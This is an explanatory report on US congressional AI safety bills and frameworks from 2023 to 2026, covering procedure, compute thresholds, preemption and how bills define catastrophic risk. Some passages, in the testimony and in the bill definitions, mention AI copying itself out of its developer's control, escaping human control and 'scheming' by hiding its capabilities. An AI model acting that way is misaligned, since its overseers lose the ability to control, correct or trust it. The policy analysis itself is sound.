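# AI Safety Bills in the US Congress since 2023 and the Role of Catastrophic Harm

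## How Congress makes law on AI, and what "catastrophic risk" means in a bill

Since 2023, members of the United States Congress have proposed rules for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some proposals would require companies to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, while others would let the government stop a model's release. Many start from the idea that the law should apply where a model could contribute to mass death, very large economic loss or a loss of human control. As of early December 2026, none had become law.

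In mid-September 2026, Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported dozens of AI bills across the two chambers. The same week, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on the most capable models, one of them still a draft.

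The federal government instead has a set of promises. In September 2026 six developers and chip makers signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as continued self-regulation. The first deadlines followed on December 3, under what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls a nonbinding accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. A company that missed that deadline would not violate any statute, and a later president could drop the arrangement. Hashim and colleagues nevertheless describe the administration's current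 approach as, in effect, approval before release, which may be right about the pressure a White House can apply. The binding rules written specifically for these developers come from states, chiefly California, New York and Illinois.

### From introduction to a vote

Any member can introduce a bill on almost any subject, so the number of bills is a poor guide to the chance that one becomes law. The chamber then refers each bill to the committee or committees that handle its subject, and most bills get no further. Committees do not formally consider every bill they receive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, and party leaders usually plan which bills advance.

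Four committees matter most for AI bills. In the House, Energy and Commerce handles business regulation, and Science, Space, and Technology handles research and technical standards. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee covers much of both fields, while Judiciary deals with liability and criminal law. A bill can be sent to more than one committee, which gives it more places to stall. The House sent the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier developers with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23, 2026, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking record *US HB9925* (2026). Sponsors' committee positions also matter, because a committee's chair largely decides which bills it takes up. The FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat,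 both belong to the relevant subcommittee of Energy and Commerce, but neither holds a leadership post on the full committee, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*.

Members often publish a discussion draft before they introduce a bill, to get comments and objections while the text is still easy to change. A draft has no bill number or committee and can't be voted on. Obernolte and Trahan released their Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026 and called it the start of a national conversation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Obernolte's office describes the FRONTIER Act as a product of that larger framework.

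The House and Senate have very different rules for handling a bill that leaves committee. The House majority can bring a bill up, limit the debate and pass it with its own votes. In the Senate, no rule lets a simple majority end debate and force a final vote, according to the Congressional Research Service. Ending debate on an ordinary bill takes 60 of the 100 senators. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), but they could hold at most 56 Senate seats, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat. Even if all 56 supported a frontier AI bill, it would need four Republican senators. It would then need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

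The Senate can pass a bill faster by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to pass it without a recorded vote, and it passes if nobody objects. Senators often give notice that they will object, which is called a hold, and usually nobody then makes the request. The bill can still pass by the slower route, but there it competes for days of floor time that the majority leader has to ration. One senator can therefore delay a bill with ninety supporters for months.

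Sponsors can also attach their text to a bill that Congress is almost certain to pass. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. It too needs 60 Senate votes if a minority is determined to block it, but few members want to defeat the whole bill over one provision they dislike. Export controls on AI chips were part of the argument over the 2026 defense bill (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Another option is budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by simple majority. The 2025 reconciliation bill included a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

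Each Congress lasts two years, and the 119th ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. A sponsor who wants to continue must reintroduce the text under a new number, and the committees start over, so the eleven approvals of summer 2026 will not carry over. Democrats take control of both chambers on the same day, so the committees will also have new chairs. A frontier AI bill published in December 2026 is therefore, realistically, a starting draft for the next Congress.

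### Which models the bills reach

Most of the bills apply to frontier models, which they identify by the amount of computing used in training. Training means running enormous amounts of text and other data through a model and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computers can run the model without repeating the training, and can try to remove its safeguards. The bills therefore treat the theft of weights as a serious incident even if nobody has misused them yet.

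Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual legal threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A leading data-center chip in 2023 had a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand such chips running continuously at that speed would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the threshold. Small firms and university laboratories use far less compute. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, used the 10^26 threshold, as did the June 2026 draft, which followed the state laws on this point.

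Compute is attractive as a threshold because a developer knows roughly how much a model will use before training begins, and nobody has to agree first on how dangerous the model is. But compute measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. As methods improve, a later model can match an older one with far less compute, and a fixed threshold then misses systems that its drafters would have wanted to cover.

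The bills handle this problem differently. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update. Under the June draft, the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, would recommend changes every year from 2028. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let a regulator raise the threshold but never lower it. The regulator would have to consider advances in algorithms and hardware. The threshold should rise if 10^26 operations become cheap, because harmless models will then exceed it. But if dangerous abilities appear in smaller training runs, the threshold should be lowered, which under the July text would require a new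 act of Congress.

Compute is rarely the only test. Several texts add tiers by revenue or spending, so that the heaviest duties fall on the largest companies.

### Floors and ceilings

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can decide how much a statute lets states regulate. When federal law displaces state law, lawyers call it preemption. A statute can set a federal floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a federal ceiling, which prevents states from requiring more of developers than the national rule does on that subject.

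The June draft would have given developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York and Illinois set a 72-hour deadline, according to a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum. If the federal rule were a floor, a developer subject to New York's law would still have to report within 72 hours, but if it were a ceiling, the developer would have 15 days in every state.

The Office of Representative Obernolte argues for a ceiling because a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Such a patchwork burdens a company that releases one model to the whole country, because the company must either track each state's terms or follow the strictest of them everywhere. The argument against a ceiling is that states passed frontier laws while Congress passed none, and that a ceiling set over a weak federal rule would leave the public with less protection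 than some states already provide.

A federal ceiling must also define which state laws it displaces, which is hard to do for AI. For three years, the June draft would have displaced state laws that specifically regulate the development of a model, while leaving states free to regulate its use. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a state chatbot law. If the law governs how a company offers a chatbot to the public, it probably survives. If compliance means changing how the model is trained or tested before release, its survival is much less clear, and courts would have to decide.

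None of the three frontier AI bills under consideration in December 2026, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

### From a fear to a legal term

Senator Hickenlooper's letter of November 2026 warns of war, blackouts and acts of terror. A statute has to be more precise than a letter, because a company lawyer must use it to decide whether to file a report, and a judge must use it to decide whether the company should have filed one. Drafters therefore break the feared catastrophe into parts, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act is a typical example.

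The first part is a threshold of harm, either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. The second is a list of causes. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists help with a weapon that is not otherwise publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, and the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition also excludes some cases, including harm that rests on information anyone could have found elsewhere.

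A case must meet every part of the definition. Suppose a model helps someone make a nerve agent that kills 200 people. The harm is clearly large enough, but whether the case qualifies still depends on what the model supplied. If it only repeated steps from a published textbook, the deaths fall outside the definition. Because the term describes a *risk*, the developer has to make this judgment in advance, about events that may never happen.

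The Hawley–Blumenthal bill instead listed kinds of harm, including loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious erosions of civil liberties and competition, according to Biometric Update. Such a list covers more harms, but it leaves more room for dispute in each case.

Once a bill has its definition, the term does work in almost every later section. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act it has five jobs:

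1. It guides who is covered. Compute and money do the daily sorting, but the regulator would have to set those thresholds to fit the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk.
2. It shapes what they must do. The larger developers would write and follow a frontier AI framework, a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.
3. It enters into what they must report. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true is a critical safety incident, alongside events such as stolen weights and loss of control.
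4. It fixes when the government may intervene. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model only on the ground of an *imminent* catastrophic risk.
5. It marks out which state laws fall, namely those that put new duties on developers in transparency, auditing or incident reporting about catastrophic risk.

A small change to the definition therefore affects several parts of the bill. The June draft did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident; the July bill did, as the state laws do. Under the July definition, harm that builds up over many separate events does not count, however large the total. Developers have less to plan for, and the Commerce Secretary has fewer grounds for an order. But the states keep more of their own laws, because the bill overrides state law only on catastrophic risk. A member who wants strict federal duties and a member who mainly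 wants to remove state rules can thus both have reason to prefer a broad definition.

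## 2023 and 2024: the first hearings, frameworks and bills

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable AI models. ChatGPT had been public for less than six months. Richard Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Blumenthal called the hearing the first in a series meant to write the rules of AI.

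Catastrophe was a minor theme at the hearing. In the transcript, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), senators asked mostly about elections, jobs, copyright, privacy and children. Blumenthal described mass unemployment as his biggest nightmare. The list of possible harms that Hawley read out near the end included lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinion, and damage to free elections, but not deaths. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, said the hearing had hardly touched long-term risk.

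The exception was John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who asked the witnesses to suppose that someone might use AI to kill everybody and to name two or three rules they would write. Altman wanted an agency to license any effort above a certain level of capability, tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, and independent audits. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, then asked how a statute would say which models it covered. Altman replied that a training compute threshold would be easiest, though it might have to fall as algorithms improved. He would have preferred to define dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents, but Congress has mostly used compute.

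Senators also disagreed, though not along party lines, about who should regulate AI. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licenses, as the government does with nuclear plants. Hawley thought agencies usually end up serving the industries they regulate, and proposed letting injured people sue instead. Blumenthal warned that company scientists would outmaneuver any agency that lacked its own experts.

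Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for uses that could do the most harm. IBM saw no need for a new agency. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that the same model can write a joke or produce material for election fraud, so anyone writing rules based on use has to guess what people will do with it. Within two years, senators had introduced a bill reflecting each position.

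### Amodei's warning about biology

The subcommittee met again on July 25, 2023, and this time the witnesses talked about catastrophe at length. Four days earlier, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them unspecific and unenforceable, according to the July transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

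Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most specific claim. His company had spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Some of the necessary steps depend on knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. The researchers found that models at the time could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) extrapolated that there was a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing pieces within two to three years.

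Senators could do little to check the forecast, because Amodei only outlined the study and the company that ran it also sold the product. But he had told them what the specific danger was, how it could arise and when. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion for publicly available information depends on the same distinction he used to explain the danger.

Amodei said he put biology ahead of loss of control because the long-term danger from autonomous systems, though serious, was too abstract to legislate on directly. He suggested that Congress work on nearer risks as practice. He asked for mandatory safety tests during development and before release, and for money to improve the tests, since nobody yet knew how to find everything a model could do. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, oversee the testing, though he would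 accept another body if it could start quickly. He conceded that such standards might slow AI development substantially, and said that might be necessary.

The two academics on the panel were more worried about control. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, wanted licenses for developers and estimated that good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100. Regulation would not stop people who ignored it, so he also wanted publicly directed research on countermeasures. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked for a kill switch that operators must use if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself. He also wanted the government to take systems that broke the rules off the market until their makers could show they would not break them again, partly because he expected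 the threat of a recall to push some private investment toward safety. By his figures, investors were putting about $10 billion a month into start-ups pursuing human-level AI, far more than any agency could spend on safety.

Senator Blumenthal noted that a company that discovered something alarming in its own model had no duty to tell anyone. All three witnesses nodded when he asked whether the law should require disclosure. Amodei saw hard tradeoffs in other areas of AI policy, but not in this requirement.

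### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for legislation on September 8, 2023. The Georgetown research center CSET lists its five parts as licensing, legal accountability, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

A company would have to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a license if it developed a sophisticated general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, or a model for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The license would depend on the company's arrangements for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, according to *Oversight of AI*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring. People harmed by an AI system could sue, and the company could not use as a defense Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms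 from liability for what their users post.

The sponsors had combined Graham's license with Hawley's lawsuits. The combination makes sense because a court can act only after someone has been harmed, while a licensing body can act earlier but may miss things or grow too close to the companies. Their proposal covered GPT-4 because it was sophisticated and facial recognition because of how it was used, regardless of whether either could cause a catastrophe. A bill along these lines would have had to settle licensing, civil liability, export controls and child safety together.

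Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The two senators never introduced one in that Congress. They had already introduced the Section 230 part as a separate bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993), in June 2023. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. In 2025, the two senators introduced a bill centered on testing.

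The White House acted without Congress on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report to the government, including on the results of their safety tests. Later drafters usually adopted this threshold. The order also gave companies a slightly perverse incentive. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, pointed out to the Senate a month later that a developer required to report test results but not to run tests has a reason to run fewer.

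### The forum on doomsday scenarios

Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to control AI more capable than people. He wrote his statement for one of the AI Insight Forums, a series of closed-door meetings. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, set them up because he thought ordinary committee hearings were inadequate for the subject, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. He ran them with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

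The eighth forum, on December 6, 2023, covered long-term risk and what its title called doomsday scenarios. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, asked whether AI might help someone create a deadly new pathogen or might surpass the smartest humans, and asked the participants to consider what guardrails, "if any", Congress should adopt. His office published statements from fifteen participants, including Bengio and Russell, senior figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, a venture capitalist and several people who worked on AI's present-day harms.

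Bourgon argued that developers would probably soon build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, that nobody knew how to reliably give such systems goals that match people's, and that the most likely result of building them anyway was human extinction. He agreed that the models of 2023 posed no such threat. He wanted a new office to license frontier development. In the meantime, he called for mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities and for giving the government's new AI Safety Institute the power to stop development that posed an unacceptable risk. He also suggested that Congress make rigorous testing part of developers' duty of care.

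Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, thought the fears were vastly overhyped. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, compared regulating large models to regulating powerful electric motors. A strong motor can do more damage than a weak one, but either can go into a dangerous medical device, so he thought it made more sense to regulate the device. He suspected that some large companies were promoting fear to get licensing rules that would keep out competitors, especially those giving their software away.

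Ng also tried to estimate the probability of extinction. He broke one scenario into steps and gave each a probability: less than 0.1% that a leading AI system would adopt a goal fatal to humanity, less than 1% that other systems would fail to stop it, and less than 1% that it would gain the means to kill everyone. Multiplied together, these give a probability of less than 1 in 10 million over a century. He offered this as an illustration of the method, and the result is very sensitive to the guesses. If each probability were ten times higher, the result would be 1 in 10,000. Ng based the lowest figure partly on how well existing systems behaved, but he and Bourgon disagreed about whether that is good evidence of how far more capable systems would behave.

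Participants in the room split along similar lines, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Young told reporters that the Senate needed a way to measure the many levels of risk between doomsday and no doomsday. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, listed some points he thought everyone could accept, including guardrails against a race to the bottom and more research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He did not say who should have to follow the guardrails, or when.

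Amodei, Bourgon and Ng agreed on one practical measure, more federal money for NIST to study dangerous capabilities, although they disagreed about what NIST would find. A senator could support the funding without deciding who was right.

### Four threats

On April 16, 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) sent Schumer's group a much narrower proposal. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), from King's office, called it the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with extreme risks from advanced AI. The senators meant biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and they set no threshold for deaths or dollar damage.

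The framework covered a model only if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and the model was either broadly capable or intended for work in one of the four dangerous fields. It did not cover bias, fraud, lost jobs or election interference, however serious.

The senators wanted oversight to begin with hardware. Companies that sold or rented very large amounts of computing power would have to check who their customers were and report major purchases or use. A developer would notify the government before training a frontier model, secure it against theft and build in safeguards against the four threats. The developer would need a license before release, and the licensing body would evaluate only those safeguards. Licenses could come in tiers, so anyone could download a low-risk model while only vetted customers could use a more dangerous one.

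The senators did not choose a regulator. They listed a body to coordinate existing agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency as options, so the argument of May 2023 remained largely unsettled. But an overseer with only four threats to consider could borrow staff from agencies that already worked on weapons and cyberattacks.

MIRI welcomed the framework, but its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that the framework covered misuse and neglected the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems, which could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people. This seems right as a description of the text. A developer could satisfy a licensing body that its model would refuse to help with a nerve agent without knowing whether the model would stay within its own limits. But the government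 knew roughly how to test for help with a nerve agent. Later drafters added loss of control to their lists, though some did not define it.

The framework became a bill on December 19, 2024, when the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616). This time they named a regulator, a new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department led by a Senate-confirmed official. The office would review frontier models before deployment for the same four threats. The bill also placed duties on large data centers and sellers of advanced chips. Its new title presented it as a way to keep America ahead and gave no indication that it was about weapons of mass destruction.

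### Rules for uses

John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) on November 15, 2023, with Hickenlooper among the cosponsors. Its approach was close to IBM's. The bill's duties depended on the decisions an AI system helped to make, regardless of the amount of computing behind the system.

The bill had two main tiers. Deployers of "high-impact" systems, which affected a person's access to things like housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance, would have to file regular transparency reports with the Commerce Department. "Critical-impact" systems were those used in certain sensitive settings, such as running critical infrastructure or collecting biometric data without consent. Organizations responsible for those systems would assess the risks in advance and certify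 for themselves that they met federal testing standards, and the bill would not require anyone to get a license.

| Proposal | Who was covered | What triggered duties | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | Sophistication or use; harm, for lawsuits | New independent body, and the courts |
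| Thune–Klobuchar bill, November 2023 | Organizations developing or deploying AI for listed decisions | Use | Commerce Department |
| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework, April 2024 | Frontier developers and suppliers of large-scale computing | Compute, together with general capability or a dangerous field | Left open |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Frontier developers, large data centers and chip sellers | Frontier development and deployment; large-scale computing | New office in the Commerce Department |

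The two approaches barely overlapped, and Congress could have passed both bills with little conflict. A small company selling a program that ranks job applicants would have had to report on it under the Thune–Klobuchar bill, but the Romney group's proposal would not have covered it. The Romney group wanted a large developer to report a model that could help design a pathogen before training began, even if the developer planned to keep the model inside the company. The Thune–Klobuchar bill would have required nothing of that developer until someone put the model to one of the bill's listed uses, which did not include making a pathogen. A use-based law comes too late if the danger is in the model itself, and a law for frontier models misses nearly all the harm if most of it comes from ordinary decisions about jobs and loans.

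### Why no frontier bill passed

Schumer's group published its conclusions on May 15, 2024, as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the Senate roadmap. Its best-known recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defense AI research to at least $32 billion a year. On catastrophic risk, the four senators mostly asked others for further work. They asked committees to develop a framework for deciding when the law should require tests before a model's release. They also wanted a better definition of artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most tasks, and an assessment of how likely and how dangerous it was. These questions were sensible, but the Judiciary subcommittee had asked versions of them a year earlier, and the roadmap contained no bill text.

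The House moved more slowly and paid less attention to catastrophic risk. In February 2024, its leaders created a task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, co-chaired by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The task force reported on December 17, 2024, two days before the Romney bill appeared. Its report had chapters on fifteen subjects, including agriculture, small business and energy, but none on catastrophic risk or frontier models. It found limited evidence for restricting open models, whose weights anyone can download, and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks. More generally, the members favored small steps and existing regulators. Eighteen months later, Obernolte helped write the Great American AI Act draft, a large shift from his earlier position.

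Congress had little chance to consider or reject licensing. Blumenthal and Hawley never produced the text of their licensing bill, and the Romney group introduced theirs fifteen days before the Congress ended, so no committee had time to examine it or vote on it. The failure came earlier, in the fifteen months when several senators of both parties said they wanted binding rules for frontier models but none of them put a full set into a bill.

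Weaker measures did not pass either. On July 31, 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Thune–Klobuchar bill and the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), which would have given the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis and relied on voluntary standards. The House Science Committee approved a similar bill by Obernolte (H.R. 9497) in September. These bills came close to the positions that Amodei, Bourgon and Ng shared, but all of them expired when that Congress ended. The strength of the licensing proposals therefore cannot fully explain why legislation failed. Scarce floor time in an election year probably mattered more, and perhaps so did the executive order, which let members feel that someone was already monitoring the largest models.

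The order had become a partisan issue by then. In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal it, and in November Republicans won the presidency and the Senate. When the new Congress met on January 3, 2025, Romney had retired and Thune, whose own bill had never received floor time, was majority leader and controlled the Senate's schedule. On January 20 President Trump revoked Biden's order, ending the only federal rule that had required frontier developers to report their safety tests.

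## 2025: the fight over state laws and the first mandatory testing bill

By the spring of 2025, the federal government had no binding rules for frontier developers, and state legislatures were writing their own. House Republicans tried to stop them in May by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the reconciliation bill containing President Trump's tax and spending plans. An early version, printed in Fortune (2025), would have barred states from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Automated decision systems include software that helps decide things like who gets a loan, so the ban would have covered far more than frontier models.

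The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22. Before the vote, according to the privacy association IAPP, its drafters changed the moratorium to cover laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce and to exempt state laws that imposed criminal penalties. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, said in June that she had not known about the moratorium, a small part of a very large bill, and would otherwise have voted no. Her vote would have been enough to defeat the bill.

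Supporters of the ban wanted to spare companies from having to follow different rules in different states. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune that AI does not understand state borders, though he was unsure the ban could get through Senate procedure. The White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks backed the ban, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes it as the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta.

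Moreno had reason to doubt, because the Senate can use reconciliation only for provisions that mainly affect the budget, and a ban on state laws neither raises nor spends money. On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, published a version that did involve money, by tying the moratorium to $500 million in new federal broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. A state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up its share of the funding.

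Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, thought much more money was at stake. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she accuses the drafters of holding the program's whole $42 billion hostage. The amount matters because a state might decline a share of $500 million to keep its laws, but few could afford to lose their part of $42 billion.

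### Who broke with the moratorium, and why

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the senator who mattered most. She argued that the Senate text would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy, according to Inside Privacy. In late June she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. The exemptions covered children's online safety and artists' rights to their own likeness, according to Particle.news' *Senate Votes 99-1 to Restore State Authority Over AI Regulation*. Cantwell said the compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", IAPP reported.

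The deal lasted only a few days. On the evening of June 30, Blackburn joined Cantwell, Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early the next morning. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

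The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz must have been among the 99, though he had been negotiating to save the provision a few days earlier. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, senators who liked the moratorium had little to gain from going on record for a provision that was going to fail. The vote shows that the moratorium could not pass in that form, but the 99 senators did not necessarily all want states to regulate AI.

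Opponents also had different reasons. Blackburn mainly wanted to protect children, but also performers. She said on the Senate floor that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes while states had acted, and that states were "protecting children in the virtual space", according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. An exemption can in principle meet this kind of objection, which is why she and Cruz could briefly agree.

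An exemption does much less to satisfy people who think the federal government should not suspend state laws. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, by Cantwell's count. So did the House Freedom Caucus, a group of very conservative Republicans, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The law firm Mintz, in *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), attributes the moratorium's removal to arguments about consumer protection and state sovereignty.

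Catastrophic risk played a small part in the moratorium debate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt" and wanted Congress to make developers disclose how they test powerful models and plan to reduce the risks, Biometric Update reported. But Cantwell's examples of state action concerned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. The senators also had no state law on catastrophic risk to defend. New York's legislature had passed a bill in June, but the governor had not signed it, and California's bill was still pending.

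The moratorium would still have applied to both measures, because they rely on civil penalties and the House's exemption was for criminal penalties. The state laws on catastrophic risk therefore survived largely because of senators who were worried about other issues.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would have required developers to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing, in place of the license in the senators' 2023 framework. The tests would give Congress evidence for deciding on permanent rules later. The department was a plausible place for tests involving classified information because it already runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and does national security research.

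The bill would cover a developer once it took steps to begin a training run above 10^26 operations. The developer would then have to take part in the program and hand over whatever the Energy Secretary needed, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting these duties. Deployment meant giving anyone outside the company access, including by publishing the weights. Internal use would not count as deployment, but the developer would still have to cooperate with the program.

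A violation would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. At the minimum rate, a full year of violations would cost $365 million, which would ruin a small developer but might be bearable for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue and a valuable model to sell. Biometric Update argued that the penalty would hurt even the largest companies and stop them from treating fines as a cost of doing business, but this is doubtful at the minimum rate.

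Under the bill, the Energy Department would test a model and give the developer a report on the risks it found, but the Secretary could not block a release over bad test results. Reason (2025) nevertheless described the bill as requiring approval. The Secretary could keep asking for more material, and a developer that had not supplied it could not release the model. The bill also set no deadline for finishing an evaluation, so the government would have had some power to delay a release.

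The program would have to start within 90 days of enactment. Testers would have to try to defeat a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those of real attackers. Within 360 days, the Secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing and monitoring the use of AI hardware, and update it every year. The first plan could draw on only about nine months of testing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

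Beyond testing, if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would have had to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". The bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that can match or exceed people across most tasks and could modify itself in ways that escape human control. This requirement would not have authorized the government to take over a company.

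### What counted as an adverse AI incident

The tests were meant to estimate how likely each model was to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The definition covers loss of control, the risk that an adversary will turn a system into a weapon, and threats to critical infrastructure. It also covers scheming, in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do. Attempted incidents count, as does "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", though the "and" leaves it unclear whether all three must be eroded at once.

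The labor clause fits poorly with the rest of the program. A tester can ask a model for help with a cyberattack and see what it produces. No such test can show whether the model will damage the labor market, because that depends on how many employers adopt it, what it costs and which jobs they decide to cut. The department would also have had to forecast the economy. But the clause broadened the bill's appeal. The announcement from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), presented civil liberties and labor protections alongside national security and did not open with the risk of mass death.

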